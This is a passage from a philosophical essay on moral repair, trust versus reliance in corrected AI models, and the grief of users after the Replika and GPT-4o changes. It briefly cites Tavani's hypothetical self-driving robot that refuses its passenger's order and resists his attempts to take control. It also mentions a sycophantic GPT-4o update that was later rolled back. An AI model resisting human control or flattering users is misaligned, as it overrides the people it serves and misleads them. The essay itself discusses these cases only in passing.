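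Strang and colleagues apply their results only to cases in which both sides are willing to meet, and the offenders in the trials had already accepted responsibility for their crimes. We can therefore learn little from the trials about the wrongdoers who worry Walker most, those who admit nothing. The reviewers were also not entirely independent. One had written the initial research design for all ten trials, and two had directed the operation of seven that other researchers evaluated. However, members of the team had themselves conducted the only trial in which conferences seemed to increase crime.

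The reviewers call their findings evidence about a policy rather than a theory, since no existing theory fully explains how a conference changes what people do or feel. The results fit Walker's claim that victims need to be heard and to have the wrong acknowledged. They don't confirm her whole account, because a victim can be satisfied with how the police and courts handled her case and still be afraid of her neighbors.

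Later evidence is similar but leaves the size of the effect on crime uncertain. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Restorative Justice Technical Report* (2021) still relied on this review and one other, and called for an update of the global evidence. *Effectiveness of Restorative Justice Principles in Juvenile Justice* (2017) found a moderate reduction in reoffending among young people, with smaller effects in randomized studies. A 2023 analysis of 27 studies, described in the John Howard Society of Canada's *Research shows modest advantages for restorative justice*, found greater satisfaction among victims and offenders and slightly less reoffending.

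### Bad relationships and lasting wrongs

The word "repair" suggests that something once worked, but some relationships were never good. A family may have mistreated a servant from the day she arrived, and a state may never have treated one of its minorities as citizens whose complaints counted. Bessone raised a similar doubt about Michel's idea that repair restores an earlier equilibrium.

Walker defines moral repair as creating trust and hope as well as restoring them. The aim is a morally adequate relationship, whether or not the parties ever had one. In *Moral Vulnerability and the Task of Reparations* (2014), Walker argues that the most basic issue after mass violence or historical injustice is whether the people wronged have the standing to call others to account. Giving a servant back what she had before would not help if she has never had that standing.

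This answer makes moral repair harder to distinguish from treating people justly. Walker's "creating" also seems to blur Spelman's line between repairers and creators. But moral repair still differs from just treatment. A new employer owes the servant decent treatment, while her old employers also owe her an acknowledgment of the years in which she didn't get it.

Some wrongs also do damage that nothing can reverse. Walker quotes Jean Améry, who wrote of his torture in a German prison that "twenty-two years later I am still dangling over the ground". An apology would not have ended his suffering. Walker accepts that "no wrong is ever undone", and that victims have to bear or overcome much of the pain alone. Others can still affect what happens next, including whether anyone acknowledges the wrong. Even then, she says, repair is sometimes impossible.

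Améry's case also shows how talk of repair can be misused. Walker notes that people often urge survivors of genocide to forgive and may regard their anger as an obstacle to a normal society. If repair is judged by the community's comfort, it becomes one more demand on the victims. Walker's account partly guards against this, because it starts from what victims need and does not require them to forgive.

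### The wrongdoer's character

Wilburn admires the book but thinks that Walker neglects the wrongdoer's character, which is also badly in need of repair. An acknowledgment is little comfort if the wrongdoer is likely to repeat the wrong, so Wilburn treats acknowledgment as a first step toward becoming someone who would no longer do it. He thinks that sincere repentance includes a commitment to improve, and that continuing signs of improvement help victims to forgive.

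Walker could reply that if repair had to wait for better character, victims would depend on the people least likely to change. Wilburn concedes that hoping for much improvement may be unrealistic after atrocities. Kelly (2010), in *Reparative Justice*, writes that some wrongdoers may be unable to understand morality or be moved by it. She suggests that it may still be better for them to bear the burden of repair than to leave it to their victims or innocent people. If so, some repair is possible even when the wrongdoer does not reform.

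Wilburn's objection is harder to answer for everyday wrongs. If a friend apologizes every time he forgets to pay back a loan, his apologies will eventually be worth nothing. Radzik counts moral improvement as part of atonement, and Vives-Gabriel (2025), in *A framework for dealing with corporate legacies of irresponsibility*, places reform alongside reparation, retribution and reintegration. Walker's account has room for reform, since people need some reason to trust again, but she says less about it than about the other parts. Wilburn does not think reform can replace amends.

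Corrective training resembles this part of moral repair more than any other, since it also aims to prevent a repetition. But Wilburn wants the wrongdoer to recognize the wrong, regret it and commit to changing. Suppose a doctor secretly gave the football club's treasurer a drug that removed any temptation to steal. The club's money would be safer, but the families would have learned nothing about how he regarded what he did to them. *What is Criminal Rehabilitation?* lists restoring an offender's relationships or standing as one of five separate conceptions of rehabilitation, and the drug would do nothing toward it.

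Corrective training also changes the model, not the company employees who may have wronged Ana. If they released the assistant carelessly, Wilburn's kind of reform would require them to become more careful, but they could retrain the model without becoming any more careful.

### The two repairs compared

People who live with technology seem to recognize this distinction on their own. In *From Rights to Rites* (2026), a study of smart-home AI, participants consistently distinguished correcting a technical fault from what the study calls ethical restoration, which means acknowledging what the fault meant to people and showing them respect again. The study treats the two as complementary, so that lessons from an incident, for example, should inform the design.

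Research on repair shops suggests that repairing artifacts and repairing relationships are less distinct in practice. *Exchange, obligation, accountability* (2026), a study of technology repair in Kampala, argues that people who repair devices also repair relations and communities, and that their work depends on shared judgments of what is fair or shady. A technician who mends a phone promptly and charges an honest price may well restore a customer's faith in the trade, but she does this through how she deals with the customer. If she mended the phone equally well but overcharged him, she would damage the relationship.

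The two kinds of repair also differ in how we can tell whether they worked. A mechanic can test a repaired car by driving it, but a wrongdoer can't tell whether he has restored trust and hope by inspecting his own work, because they belong to other people. Those people don't always have the final word. If a victim rejects a generous and sincere attempt at amends, others can still judge that the wrongdoer has done what he ought to do, even though the relationship remains broken.

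| | Repair of an artifact | Moral repair |
|---|---|---|
| What is broken | The artifact's ability to serve its use | Trust and hope in shared standards, and often the victim's standing |
| Who acts | Anyone with the skill and access to do the work | The wrongdoer and others who share responsibility, with the community doing what it can if they refuse |
| Whom they address | Nobody, necessarily | The victim first, then the community |
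| Who judges success | Engineers and users, by testing the artifact against its use | Mainly the victim, together with the community whose standards the wrongdoer broke |
| What failure looks like | The artifact malfunctions again, or the work has broken something else | Denial, silence, or payment without acknowledgment, any of which may injure the victim a second time |

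## Whether a fix restores trust or only reliance

Suppose Ana goes back to the pharmacy's assistant after it is retrained. It gives her the right dose, and within a few months she is using it as often as she did before she fell ill. The pharmacy can't infer from this that she trusts the assistant again, because people also go back to things they merely depend on. After a broken elevator is fixed, most people in the building will use it the next morning, but it would be odd to say that it had won back their trust.

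### Betrayal and disappointment

Most philosophers who write about trust treat it as reliance with something added. According to Richard Holton, to rely on an event, a person only needs to plan on its happening, and can do so despite doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* surveys the main proposals about what has to be added.

Annette Baier, whose work in the 1980s set the terms of the debate, wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". An alarm clock that fails to ring can only disappoint its owner. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the difference with the example of a teacher whose colleague walks past her door every day at five minutes to noon. She starts to use this as her signal to leave for class. If the colleague stays home one day, she may be late, but she has no complaint against him unless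 he had promised to knock on her door.

Baier thought that trust is reliance on someone's goodwill, and that people feel betrayed when they discover there was none. Critics replied that a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without assuming any goodwill. Holton proposed instead that people who trust someone take a "participant stance" toward her, an idea that draws on Strawson's participant attitude. They treat her as responsible for what she does and are ready to feel betrayed by her.

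Katherine Hawley found this too broad. Her partner might treat her as a responsible person and rely on her to cook dinner every night, but still have no grounds for feeling betrayed if she didn't cook, because she never took the job on. Hawley proposes that trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet that commitment. Distrusting her means believing that she has the commitment but not relying on her to meet it. One critic challenges this proposal with the case of a sailor who felt betrayed when his rescuers kept their commitment to save the officers first, although the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats and he was struggling in the water.

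Walker writes that "trust links reliance with responsibility," and her account doesn't require a particular motive. People can be trustworthy out of pride in their role or fear of penalties, as long as they do what they should. A developer that takes care with its models only because it fears lawsuits could therefore earn trust in Walker's sense, though not in Baier's.

All of these accounts separate the betrayal from the damage. In Kelsall's *Towards a Non‑Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024), Sally tells Joanne a dark secret and Joanne passes it on to Arabella, who dies in a car accident before she can spread it. Joanne has betrayed Sally even though Sally loses nothing. Kelsall cites the philosopher Margalit, who thinks the insult in betrayal is discovering that the other person didn't have you in mind at all. Ben, who got the same bad reply as Ana but followed the label on the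 box, could feel this about the developer. If he does, better answers from the model won't show him that the developer now has him in mind.

### The argument

These accounts suggest a short argument about corrected models.

1. Trust, in the full sense, requires a party that people can hold to an expectation.
2. People cannot hold a current AI model to an expectation.
3. So what users regain toward a corrected model is reliance.

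The argument is about which attitude fits the situation, and people's actual attitudes may differ. Some users feel betrayed by a chatbot, just as some people shout at a car that won't start. The argument implies that these users' trust is misplaced, and a developer could restore that trust too by fixing the model.

The argument also covers only people who relied on the model. An affected person who never used the app has no reliance on it to regain, so restoring reliance isn't what the companies owe them.

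### Trusting a rope

Nguyen rejects the claim that trust always requires someone to hold to account. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and they feel something sharper than disappointment when one fails. People also say they trust the ground, or that they no longer can after an earthquake. Nguyen thinks philosophers have dismissed such talk too quickly. In his view, one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude, in which we rely on something without considering whether it is reliable.

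Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but tests each spot before putting weight on it. On a pavement, the same person walks without thinking about the ground. The walker would be disappointed if the field gave way, but would be shocked and feel betrayed if the pavement collapsed. Nguyen attributes this difference to the way people use unquestioning trust to make outside things part of their own agency. On this account, a phone that fails its owner resembles a failing memory or an unsteady hand.

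The description fits Ana. She took the wrong dose because she didn't check the assistant's answer. If she now compares every answer with the label, she relies on the assistant much as the walker relies on the muddy field. When she stops comparing, she will trust it again in Nguyen's sense, even if neither company has spoken to her.

Coliva's *Hinge trust* (2025) goes further in this direction. Drawing on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, she describes a basic trust in people, objects, the senses and the environment that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. She denies that this trust is reliance plus an extra factor such as goodwill or commitment. An account like hers may explain how people come to use assistants without questioning them, but it is less helpful after an incident, when users have started to look for reasons to trust them.

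Nguyen's examples show that a fix can restore more than wary use, so a choice between "trust" and "reliance" is too coarse. But they don't show that it restores the trust that concerns Walker. Nguyen says he isn't trying to make objects targets of moral criticism, and he treats trust between agents as a separate form. So the argument still holds if "trust in the full sense" means trust in someone who can answer for what they do, but "reliance" in its conclusion must then include reliance that people no longer question.

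It also isn't obvious that a developer should want unquestioning trust back. The retrained assistant still sometimes gives the double dose, and a customer who has stopped checking the label won't catch the error.

### Whether anyone can hold a model to an expectation

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) is the best-known argument that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He was responding to the guidelines for "trustworthy AI" that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. Ryan divides trust into five components: the person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it is competent, is vulnerable to what it does, may feel betrayed if it fails, and believes it has a suitable motive. He accepts that AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability, but thinks it fails on betrayal and motive.

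Ryan considers three theories of trust. On the rational theory, trust is a calculation that someone will probably come through. AI can satisfy this, but Ryan says the theory only describes reliance. On the affective theory, the trusted party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Ryan says AI can't be, because it has no feelings. On the normative theory, which is closest to Walker's, the trusted party must be an appropriate subject of blame. Ryan argues that AI can't be responsible for its actions, so this theory excludes it too.

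The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. He imagines ordering it to drive through a red light because his wife needs to get to a hospital. The robot refuses and resists his attempts to take control. Tavani feels let down, but decides it would be unfair to say that Johnny betrayed him, because the robot couldn't freely have done anything else, given its programming.

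Being programmed is a weak reason to think that resentment toward a model is misplaced. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* argues in part that people could go on resenting one another even if every human action had prior causes. A better reason is that complaining to the model doesn't correct it. Suppose an app's answer leads Ana to take a double dose of a medicine, and she tells the app that she ended up in hospital. The model may well output an apology (whether it could be a real one is a separate question), but the conversation doesn't update its weights. If another customer asks about the medicine a minute later, the same error is just as likely as before. Only the developer can change that, and only the companies behind the app can compensate Ana or explain how the error got through.

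Trusting a person can also change them. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car, even though they suspect he may abuse the favor, because they hope their trust will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It might work with the pharmacy's managers, but it would be pointless with the pharmacy's model, because Ana's trust doesn't change its weights.

Others support Ryan's conclusion. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, argues that trust has a specific function that is missing when people deal with AI systems. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). Her wording allows that a future machine could be trusted if it were enough of an agent. The premise is about current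 models, and Ryan likewise limits his case to what he calls narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Today's chatbots are much less narrow than that, so his argument from feelings needs a new defense to cover them. I think his argument from responsibility needs less revision, because a chatbot with a wide range of abilities still can't pay Ana's wages or answer to a court.

### A reply to Ryan

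In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) accept that AI systems lack motives, goodwill and moral obligations. They still want to keep the word "trust", because they think reliability leaves out too much. An algorithm that detects skin cancer may match or outperform human doctors in tests, yet some have done significantly worse on dark skin. It may also be impossible to reconstruct how the algorithm reached a diagnosis, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a mistake.

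Zanotti and colleagues propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both apply where someone is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome, and both require reliability plus some further assurance. When a coworker holds a rickety ladder, the climber gets some assurance from the coworker's moral obligation not to let him fall on purpose. With an AI system, the assurance comes from features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight.

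This gives developers a more demanding standard for a fix. If the retrained pharmacy model gave the right dose to customers who write in fluent English but often failed those who don't, its average accuracy could be excellent and it still wouldn't deserve trust in this sense. But the two assurances differ in what can follow a failure. Jessie can be ashamed of letting go, and the climber can demand to know why she did. Fairness and transparency are properties of a system, so if they are missing, the complaint has to go to the people who built or approved it. Zanotti and colleagues describe properties worth wanting in a model, and Ryan could accept nearly all of their account without calling it trust.

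### Expectations of the developer

Perhaps when users expect something of the model, they are holding its developer to that expectation. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg takes roughly this view of designed objects. As Nguyen describes his account, someone who feels betrayed by a failing iPhone really feels betrayed by the company that made it.

Nguyen doubts that this covers every case. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know the rope's history, and the manufacturer's good intentions are irrelevant. He adds that makers no longer fully understand or control some of their products, including machine-learning systems.

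The comparison with the rope is weak for a model like Ana's, because a manufacturer no longer controls a rope after selling it, while the developer can still retrain or withdraw the model behind the pharmacy's app. The point about understanding is stronger. If engineers can't predict every output, it is unreasonable to expect every output to be right. People can still expect the developer to test the model, warn them about its limits and monitor it for problems. Ryan thinks developers can't give up their responsibility just because a system behaves in ways they didn't design.

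Ryan makes a similar point about Buechner and Tavani. They used Walker's idea of default trust to argue that people can trust whole networks of humans and software, such as the one behind an eBay auction. Ryan replies that eBay's users trust the company but only rely on its website. Walker's own example is an airline passenger who resents the airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan sees no reason to think the passenger might resent the software too.

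Ana may not know that the developer exists, but Hawley's account can still apply. A parent can trust her daughter's friend to keep a promise to drive the daughter home, even though the friend promised the parent nothing. Similarly, Ana could trust the developer to keep a commitment it made to the pharmacy.

This is compatible with the claim that people can't hold the model itself to an expectation, but it shows that trust after a fix can be directed at the companies instead. Ana might rely on the model and trust or distrust either company, and these attitudes can change separately. She might think that the app is now excellent but that the pharmacy behaved shabbily.

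### What the experiments measure

Researchers have studied trust repair between people and machines for well over a decade, mostly with robots. In a typical experiment, a robot makes a mistake and then offers, for example, an apology, an explanation, a denial or a promise. The researchers then measure how people rate the robot or whether they follow its guidance.

In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) review studies published between 2020 and 2023 on apologies by robots, chatbots and other AI systems. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of another party's behavior and intentions. They follow a common practice of dividing trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. But they note that research on technology uses "trust" broadly, to include users' reliance on a system.

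A rise in perceived ability is evidence of reliance, because it concerns whether the machine can do the job. Ratings of integrity and benevolence look closer to trust, though a participant who rates a robot highly for integrity may only mean that it is consistent. An earlier study in the review found that an apology restored a robot's likeability but did much less to restore people's confidence in its intelligence.

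People's behavior is not a clear guide to trust either. Kelsall describes Sarah, who needs someone to look after her cat and considers her friends Tom and Anna equally willing and competent. She asks Tom because he lives on her street. She doesn't rely on Anna, but it would be wrong to say she doesn't trust her. Kelsall concludes that trust isn't a kind of reliance, and argues that theories which treat it as one can't explain how people come to trust again after a betrayal. Even if that conclusion is wrong, the example shows why use alone isn't good evidence of trust or distrust. A customer may leave an app because another is cheaper, or return because the pharmacy has closed its telephone line.

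### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

Esterwood and Robert tested all four kinds of message with a robot that repeatedly violated people's trust. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), a later study of explanations by robots, none of the messages restored trust to its original level. But the robot kept making mistakes, so people may not have had time to recover from one before the next. The experiment is therefore a better model of a developer announcing one failed correction after another than of a successful fix.

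*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also summarizes evidence that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring perceived ability and integrity as violations accumulate. Denial can be worse than no repair message. When a robot breaks a promise, trust falls more sharply than it does after simpler repair messages.

The drop after a broken promise is the most interesting of these results because we would expect it if people trusted the robot in Baier's sense. The teacher had no complaint until her colleague promised to knock. But people who merely rely on a robot might react in the same way. They would treat its promise as a forecast, and when the forecast failed, they would discount the robot's messages as well as its work. A researcher could try to separate the two explanations by having one robot promise not to repeat an error and another state only that a repeat is very unlikely.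 If both then repeated the error and people reacted much more strongly to the first, that would be evidence against the forecast explanation.

The evidence on blame is also mixed. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies in which the robot attributes the failure to itself can restore trust better than denials, and do fairly well across different kinds of failure. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation task by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation attributed the failure to external factors, and the least effective attributed it to a lack of integrity. Someone interested in responsibility should prefer the robot that accepts blame, while someone who only wants to predict the robot's behavior may be reassured by an external cause, because it means the robot's own abilities are intact. People in these experiments may well have both concerns.

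The exact wording also matters. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used a robot that delivered to the wrong room or ran out of power. The robot apologized by saying "I'm sorry for the mistake" and promising that it wouldn't happen again. One of its longer explanations blamed a smudge on the cameras and added that a staff member had cleaned the lens. This reports a repair, so people who respond well to it may be responding to the clean lens and not to the explanation. One of the denials blamed the room information the robot had received, which is hard to tell apart from an explanation that blames an outside cause.

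The study groups the apology with the denial, on the grounds that both give little information and deflect responsibility. The grouping makes sense if the aim is to help people predict the robot, because they learn little about the fault from either message. Walker would see the two as opposites, since apologizing ordinarily means accepting responsibility and denial means refusing it.

### Words and better performance

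Researchers have begun to study similar questions with language models. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three chatbot apologies: a rote one that used a stock formula, an empathic one that addressed the user's feelings, and an explanatory one that explained the error. Participants read about a user who pointed out the chatbot's mistake and received a single scripted apology. They generally preferred the explanatory version, though the kind of mistake and their own traits affected their choice.

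Participants' preferences between apologies don't show whether they trusted the chatbot or would rely on it. They had lost nothing, and they didn't have to decide whether to act on the chatbot's next answer. The study also had no condition without an apology, though its conclusion proposes one for future work. It therefore can't show whether Alice would have been just as satisfied with a correct answer and no apology. The popularity of explanations is compatible with people mostly wanting help deciding when to rely on the chatbot.

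Timing may matter more than wording in some situations. *When Robots Say No* describes a simulated emergency in which people had to decide whether to follow a robot out of a building. Fewer people followed the robot when it gave its repair message after the violation than when it gave the message during the violation. This is a measure of reliance, since someone who thinks a robot's makers are dishonest may still sensibly follow it out of a burning building.

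Researchers would need at least four groups to test whether improving a model's performance works as well as acknowledging its failure. After an incident, the model's answers would improve in two of the groups and stay the same in the others. In one group of each pair, the company would also acknowledge the failure and accept responsibility for it. The researchers would then measure separately whether people act on the model's next answers without checking them and whether they believe that the company would answer to them if it failed again. If the argument about accountability is right, improvement will mainly affect the first and acknowledgment the second. If improvement without acknowledgment restored both, corrective training would do more for trust than the argument implies.

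### Reasons to rely again

Even reliance is hard to regain on good grounds, because Ana can't see the model's failure rate. Suppose she asks about her medicine 35 times and gets the right dose every time. The unrepaired model, which failed one time in fifty, would have passed the same test about half the time, since $0.98^{35} \approx 0.49$. So she can hardly tell from her own experience whether anyone has fixed the model, and few customers would ask even 35 times.

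The developer has much better evidence, from thousands of tests, but Ana has to take its word for the results. That requires ordinary trust, because she would be relying on people who ought to tell her the truth and whom she could blame for misleading her. If she thinks the company is careless, she has reason to doubt its claim that the model is now safe. An independent laboratory could repeat the tests, but she would need to trust the laboratory instead.

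So reliance on a corrected model often depends on trust in someone, and a developer that neglects that trust may leave people with no good reason to rely on its work. Since neither company has told Ana about the retraining, she has hardly any more reason to use the assistant than on the day she left the hospital.

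## When a correction damages what users had with a model

Ana wants little from the pharmacy's assistant besides correct answers, so "reliance" describes what she had with it fairly well. Other people talk to a chatbot every night and give it a name, and some call it their spouse. If the developer changes the model, these users may feel that they have lost someone, even if the new version does better on every test. Their grief is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the claim that people only rely on models.

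### Replika, February 2023

Replika is a companion chatbot that Luka sells for friendship and romance. Luka marketed it as "The AI companion who cares". Subscribers could set their Replika's status to friend, partner or spouse, and could buy a lifetime subscription for $299.99 (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, 2024). They could also use it for erotic role-play. The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reproduces an advertisement, which users attributed to Replika, that promoted flirting and role-play.

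On February 3, 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data because minors could reach sexual content in the app. At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, denied that the order was the reason, though The Decoder thought the link obvious. According to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*, Luka made no official announcement, and users found out when their companions began to answer advances by changing the subject. Travis Butterworth, who had designated himself "married" to his Replika, Lily Rose, in the app, described the chatbot as "a shell of her former self" in a Reuters report that Lincoln Daily News carried. Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

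Luka relented after seven weeks. On March 24, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before February 1 could switch back to the earlier version, as Anna Tong reported for Reuters.

### GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. In the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. The company had rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that April. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, so the company saw the replacement partly as a correction.

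Users protested the removal of GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, writes that the model was back within days as a "legacy" option. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation turned emotional, whichever model the user had picked. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and it did. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day by then.

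Neither episode is a clear case of corrective training, because Luka removed a feature and OpenAI replaced one model with another. But retraining can also make a model colder or less willing to play along, so these users' reactions are a fair guide to how it might affect people.

### What users lost

De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing each of seven things, including their Replika, a pet, a car and a favorite app. The users rated how disappointed they would be by each loss and how much they would mourn it, on 100-point scales. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing the app as by losing Replika (75 for both), but they expected to mourn Replika more (64) than anything else on the list except the pet (75). These users evidently anticipated more than disappointment, which was all that Baier's alarm clock could cause its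 owner.

For another survey, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 101 users from Replika forums on Reddit. The users rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, though less so than with a close family member. They may be unusually solitary, since they felt about as close to human colleagues as to apps and brands.

Both surveys measured attitudes, and the one about loss asked people only to imagine it. To study a real loss, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before February 3 to 141 a day afterwards, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Because people were posting about four times as much overall, the share of negative posts is more informative, and it rose by 11 percentage points. That share had fallen slightly over the same weeks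 of 2022, and it fell again around a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general easily explain the rise.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems increased from 4 to 63, and posts containing the word "refund" increased from 3 to 321. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of a Replika. The automatic count therefore overstates the sadness, but most of the posts that were sad were about the companion.

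Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a later journal article in which the team added the GPT-5 launch. The article covers 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The Replika increase is more than twice the earlier estimate. Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026) explains that the team had switched to a language model to classify the posts. The size of the effect therefore probably depends on the method. De Freitas also expects people who post on these forums to react more strongly than the average user.

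Lai's study of the GPT-4o withdrawal suggests that missing the model and objecting to having had no say were separate complaints. It covers 1,482 posts on X from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The language of rights appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 15% of other posts, but the language of grief or betrayal was not significantly more common in them. These are correlations in a small group of committed protesters.

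### The relational view

If people can grieve for a model, perhaps it has moral status, meaning that it matters morally in its own right. Anything with moral status can be wronged, so Luka might have wronged Lily Rose as well as Butterworth.

Mark Coeckelbergh, in *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), and David Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), think an entity's moral status depends on how people relate to it. Most other accounts choose an inner property, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer, and then check whether the entity has it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel object that philosophers have never agreed on which property counts, and that nobody can look inside another mind to check for it. A family that takes in a dog gives it a name and a place by the fire without first assessing its consciousness, and the dog comes to matter through its life with them. Gunkel draws on the French philosopher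 Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another being places a demand on us before we know what that being is. On this relational view, an engineer couldn't settle whether Lily Rose has moral status by examining the weights.

The obvious objection is that attachment can be one-sided. People love their childhood homes and cry over characters in novels. If a developer demolishes a house, a former occupant may grieve for months, but the house has neither wronged anyone nor been wronged. *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?*, a philosophical paper on bonds with machines, describes a woman named Karen who keeps a robot dinosaur as a pet. When a friend's child accidentally destroys it, the friend apologizes and promises to buy another, but Karen doesn't want one because she had a relationship with the dinosaur she lost. Her grief is real, and a replacement may not make up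 for the loss. But the friend apologizes to Karen, and it would be strange to apologize to the dinosaur. Similarly, the posts about Replika are good evidence that users lost something they valued, but showing that anyone wronged the model, or that the model wronged its users, would take a further argument.

Defenders of the relational view can reply that a companion, unlike a house, responds to what its user types, and that the two develop habits and private jokes over months. They can also object that calling the relationship "one-way" assumes someone has already checked the companion for a mind and found none, which is the test they reject. They don't have to say that every attachment confers moral status. Coeckelbergh thinks of relations as social, shaped by a shared language and way of life, so one man's marriage in an app wouldn't by itself settle whether his companion has moral status.

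The point about answering is a good one, since a model, unlike a house, takes part in conversation. But the relational view is hard to apply when people relate to the same thing in different ways. GPT-4o was a friend to some users, a writing tool to others and a product to OpenAI, and it is unclear whose relation should decide its status. The view also has trouble explaining what is wrong with neglect. The servant whose employers mistreated her from the day she arrived was still owed decent treatment, even if nobody in the house related to her as someone who mattered. A defender can say that people should criticize bad relations, but then needs a standard that doesn't come from how people happen to relate.

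Even if Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are right, their view doesn't refute the argument that people can't hold a model to an expectation. A baby has moral status, and an adult can wrong it, but nobody can hold a baby to a promise. So the relational view might imply that people owe the model something without making the model answerable to anyone.

Some users described the change as rejection, as though the companion itself had turned them down. But they directed many of their accusations at people. One post in Lai's collection, addressed to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reads "This feels cruel, Sam." The Replika users who wanted refunds wanted them from Luka.

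The conclusion that what users regain toward a corrected model is reliance does need amending, though, because these users were also attached to the model. Someone could rely on GPT-5 for more tasks than GPT-4o ever handled well and still miss GPT-4o. A fix that makes a model more reliable can destroy what users were attached to.

### When a loss becomes a grievance

Losing something doesn't by itself give a person a complaint against whoever took it away. Suppose two companies make the same change to the same companion, and their customers grieve equally. One company sold lifetime subscriptions and invited customers to call the companion their spouse, while the other told everyone at sign-up that the companion's manner would change every few months. The first company's customers have a much stronger complaint, because the company encouraged them to expect that the companion would stay. In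 Walker's terms, their expectation was normative as well as predictive. Consumer law works somewhat similarly. According to *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, the law currently offers little to users of a companion app if the company discloses that the companion is artificial and it "performs as promoted".

Luka was close to the first company. Protecting minors was a good reason to keep them out of sexual conversations, but a weaker reason to remove a paid feature from adults without telling them. Letting earlier customers switch back partly repaired the grievance because it returned what Luka had sold them. Kuyda also acknowledged the complaint, writing that a common thread in users' stories was that their Replika's "personality was gone" (quoted in Business Insider's *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'*). Restoration could not give users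 back the seven weeks, and it didn't end the Italian case. Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that letting users go back to an earlier version of an AI companion might ease their sense of loss without removing it. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. When the companion turned cold and there was no way back, participants rated their mourning at 51 out of 100. When the company let them return to the old companion, the rating was 39, still well above the 16 among people who had the same option but whose companion hadn't changed. Because the scenario was imaginary, the experiment can't show how people feel once they actually have the old companion back.

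OpenAI's case is less clear. It sold ChatGPT as a general-purpose assistant, not a companion, but it knew that some users had become emotionally reliant on GPT-4o. Subscribers had also been paying for a choice of models. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," one of them wrote. Restoring GPT-4o addressed that complaint directly. It did less for people who objected that OpenAI could remove a model without asking them, especially once ChatGPT began to switch models in the middle of emotional conversations.

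By February 2026, users had less reason to expect GPT-4o to stay. OpenAI had already labeled it a legacy option. The company gave about two weeks' notice of the retirement, explained its reasons and promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when". Someone who had built a working routine around the restored model might fairly say that two weeks was too short, but would find it harder to argue that OpenAI had led anyone to think the model would be permanent.

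A developer can't tell from its own test results whether a change will leave users with a loss. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues described an update that let a companion hold conversations with thousands more people and fall in love with hundreds of them. Participants agreed that the companion was technically more capable than before, but they rated their mourning at 40, compared with 14 among people whose companion stayed the same.

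A developer should sometimes refuse to restore the old version that users want back. If the warmth they miss came with flattery that encouraged other people's rash decisions, restoring it would satisfy these users but risk harming others. The developer could still owe the users who miss it a warning, an explanation and some time to prepare. In August 2025, one user who had named GPT-4o Hugh posted, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform had deliberately designed how users' relationships with chatbots end.

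## Whether the model itself can apologize or make amends

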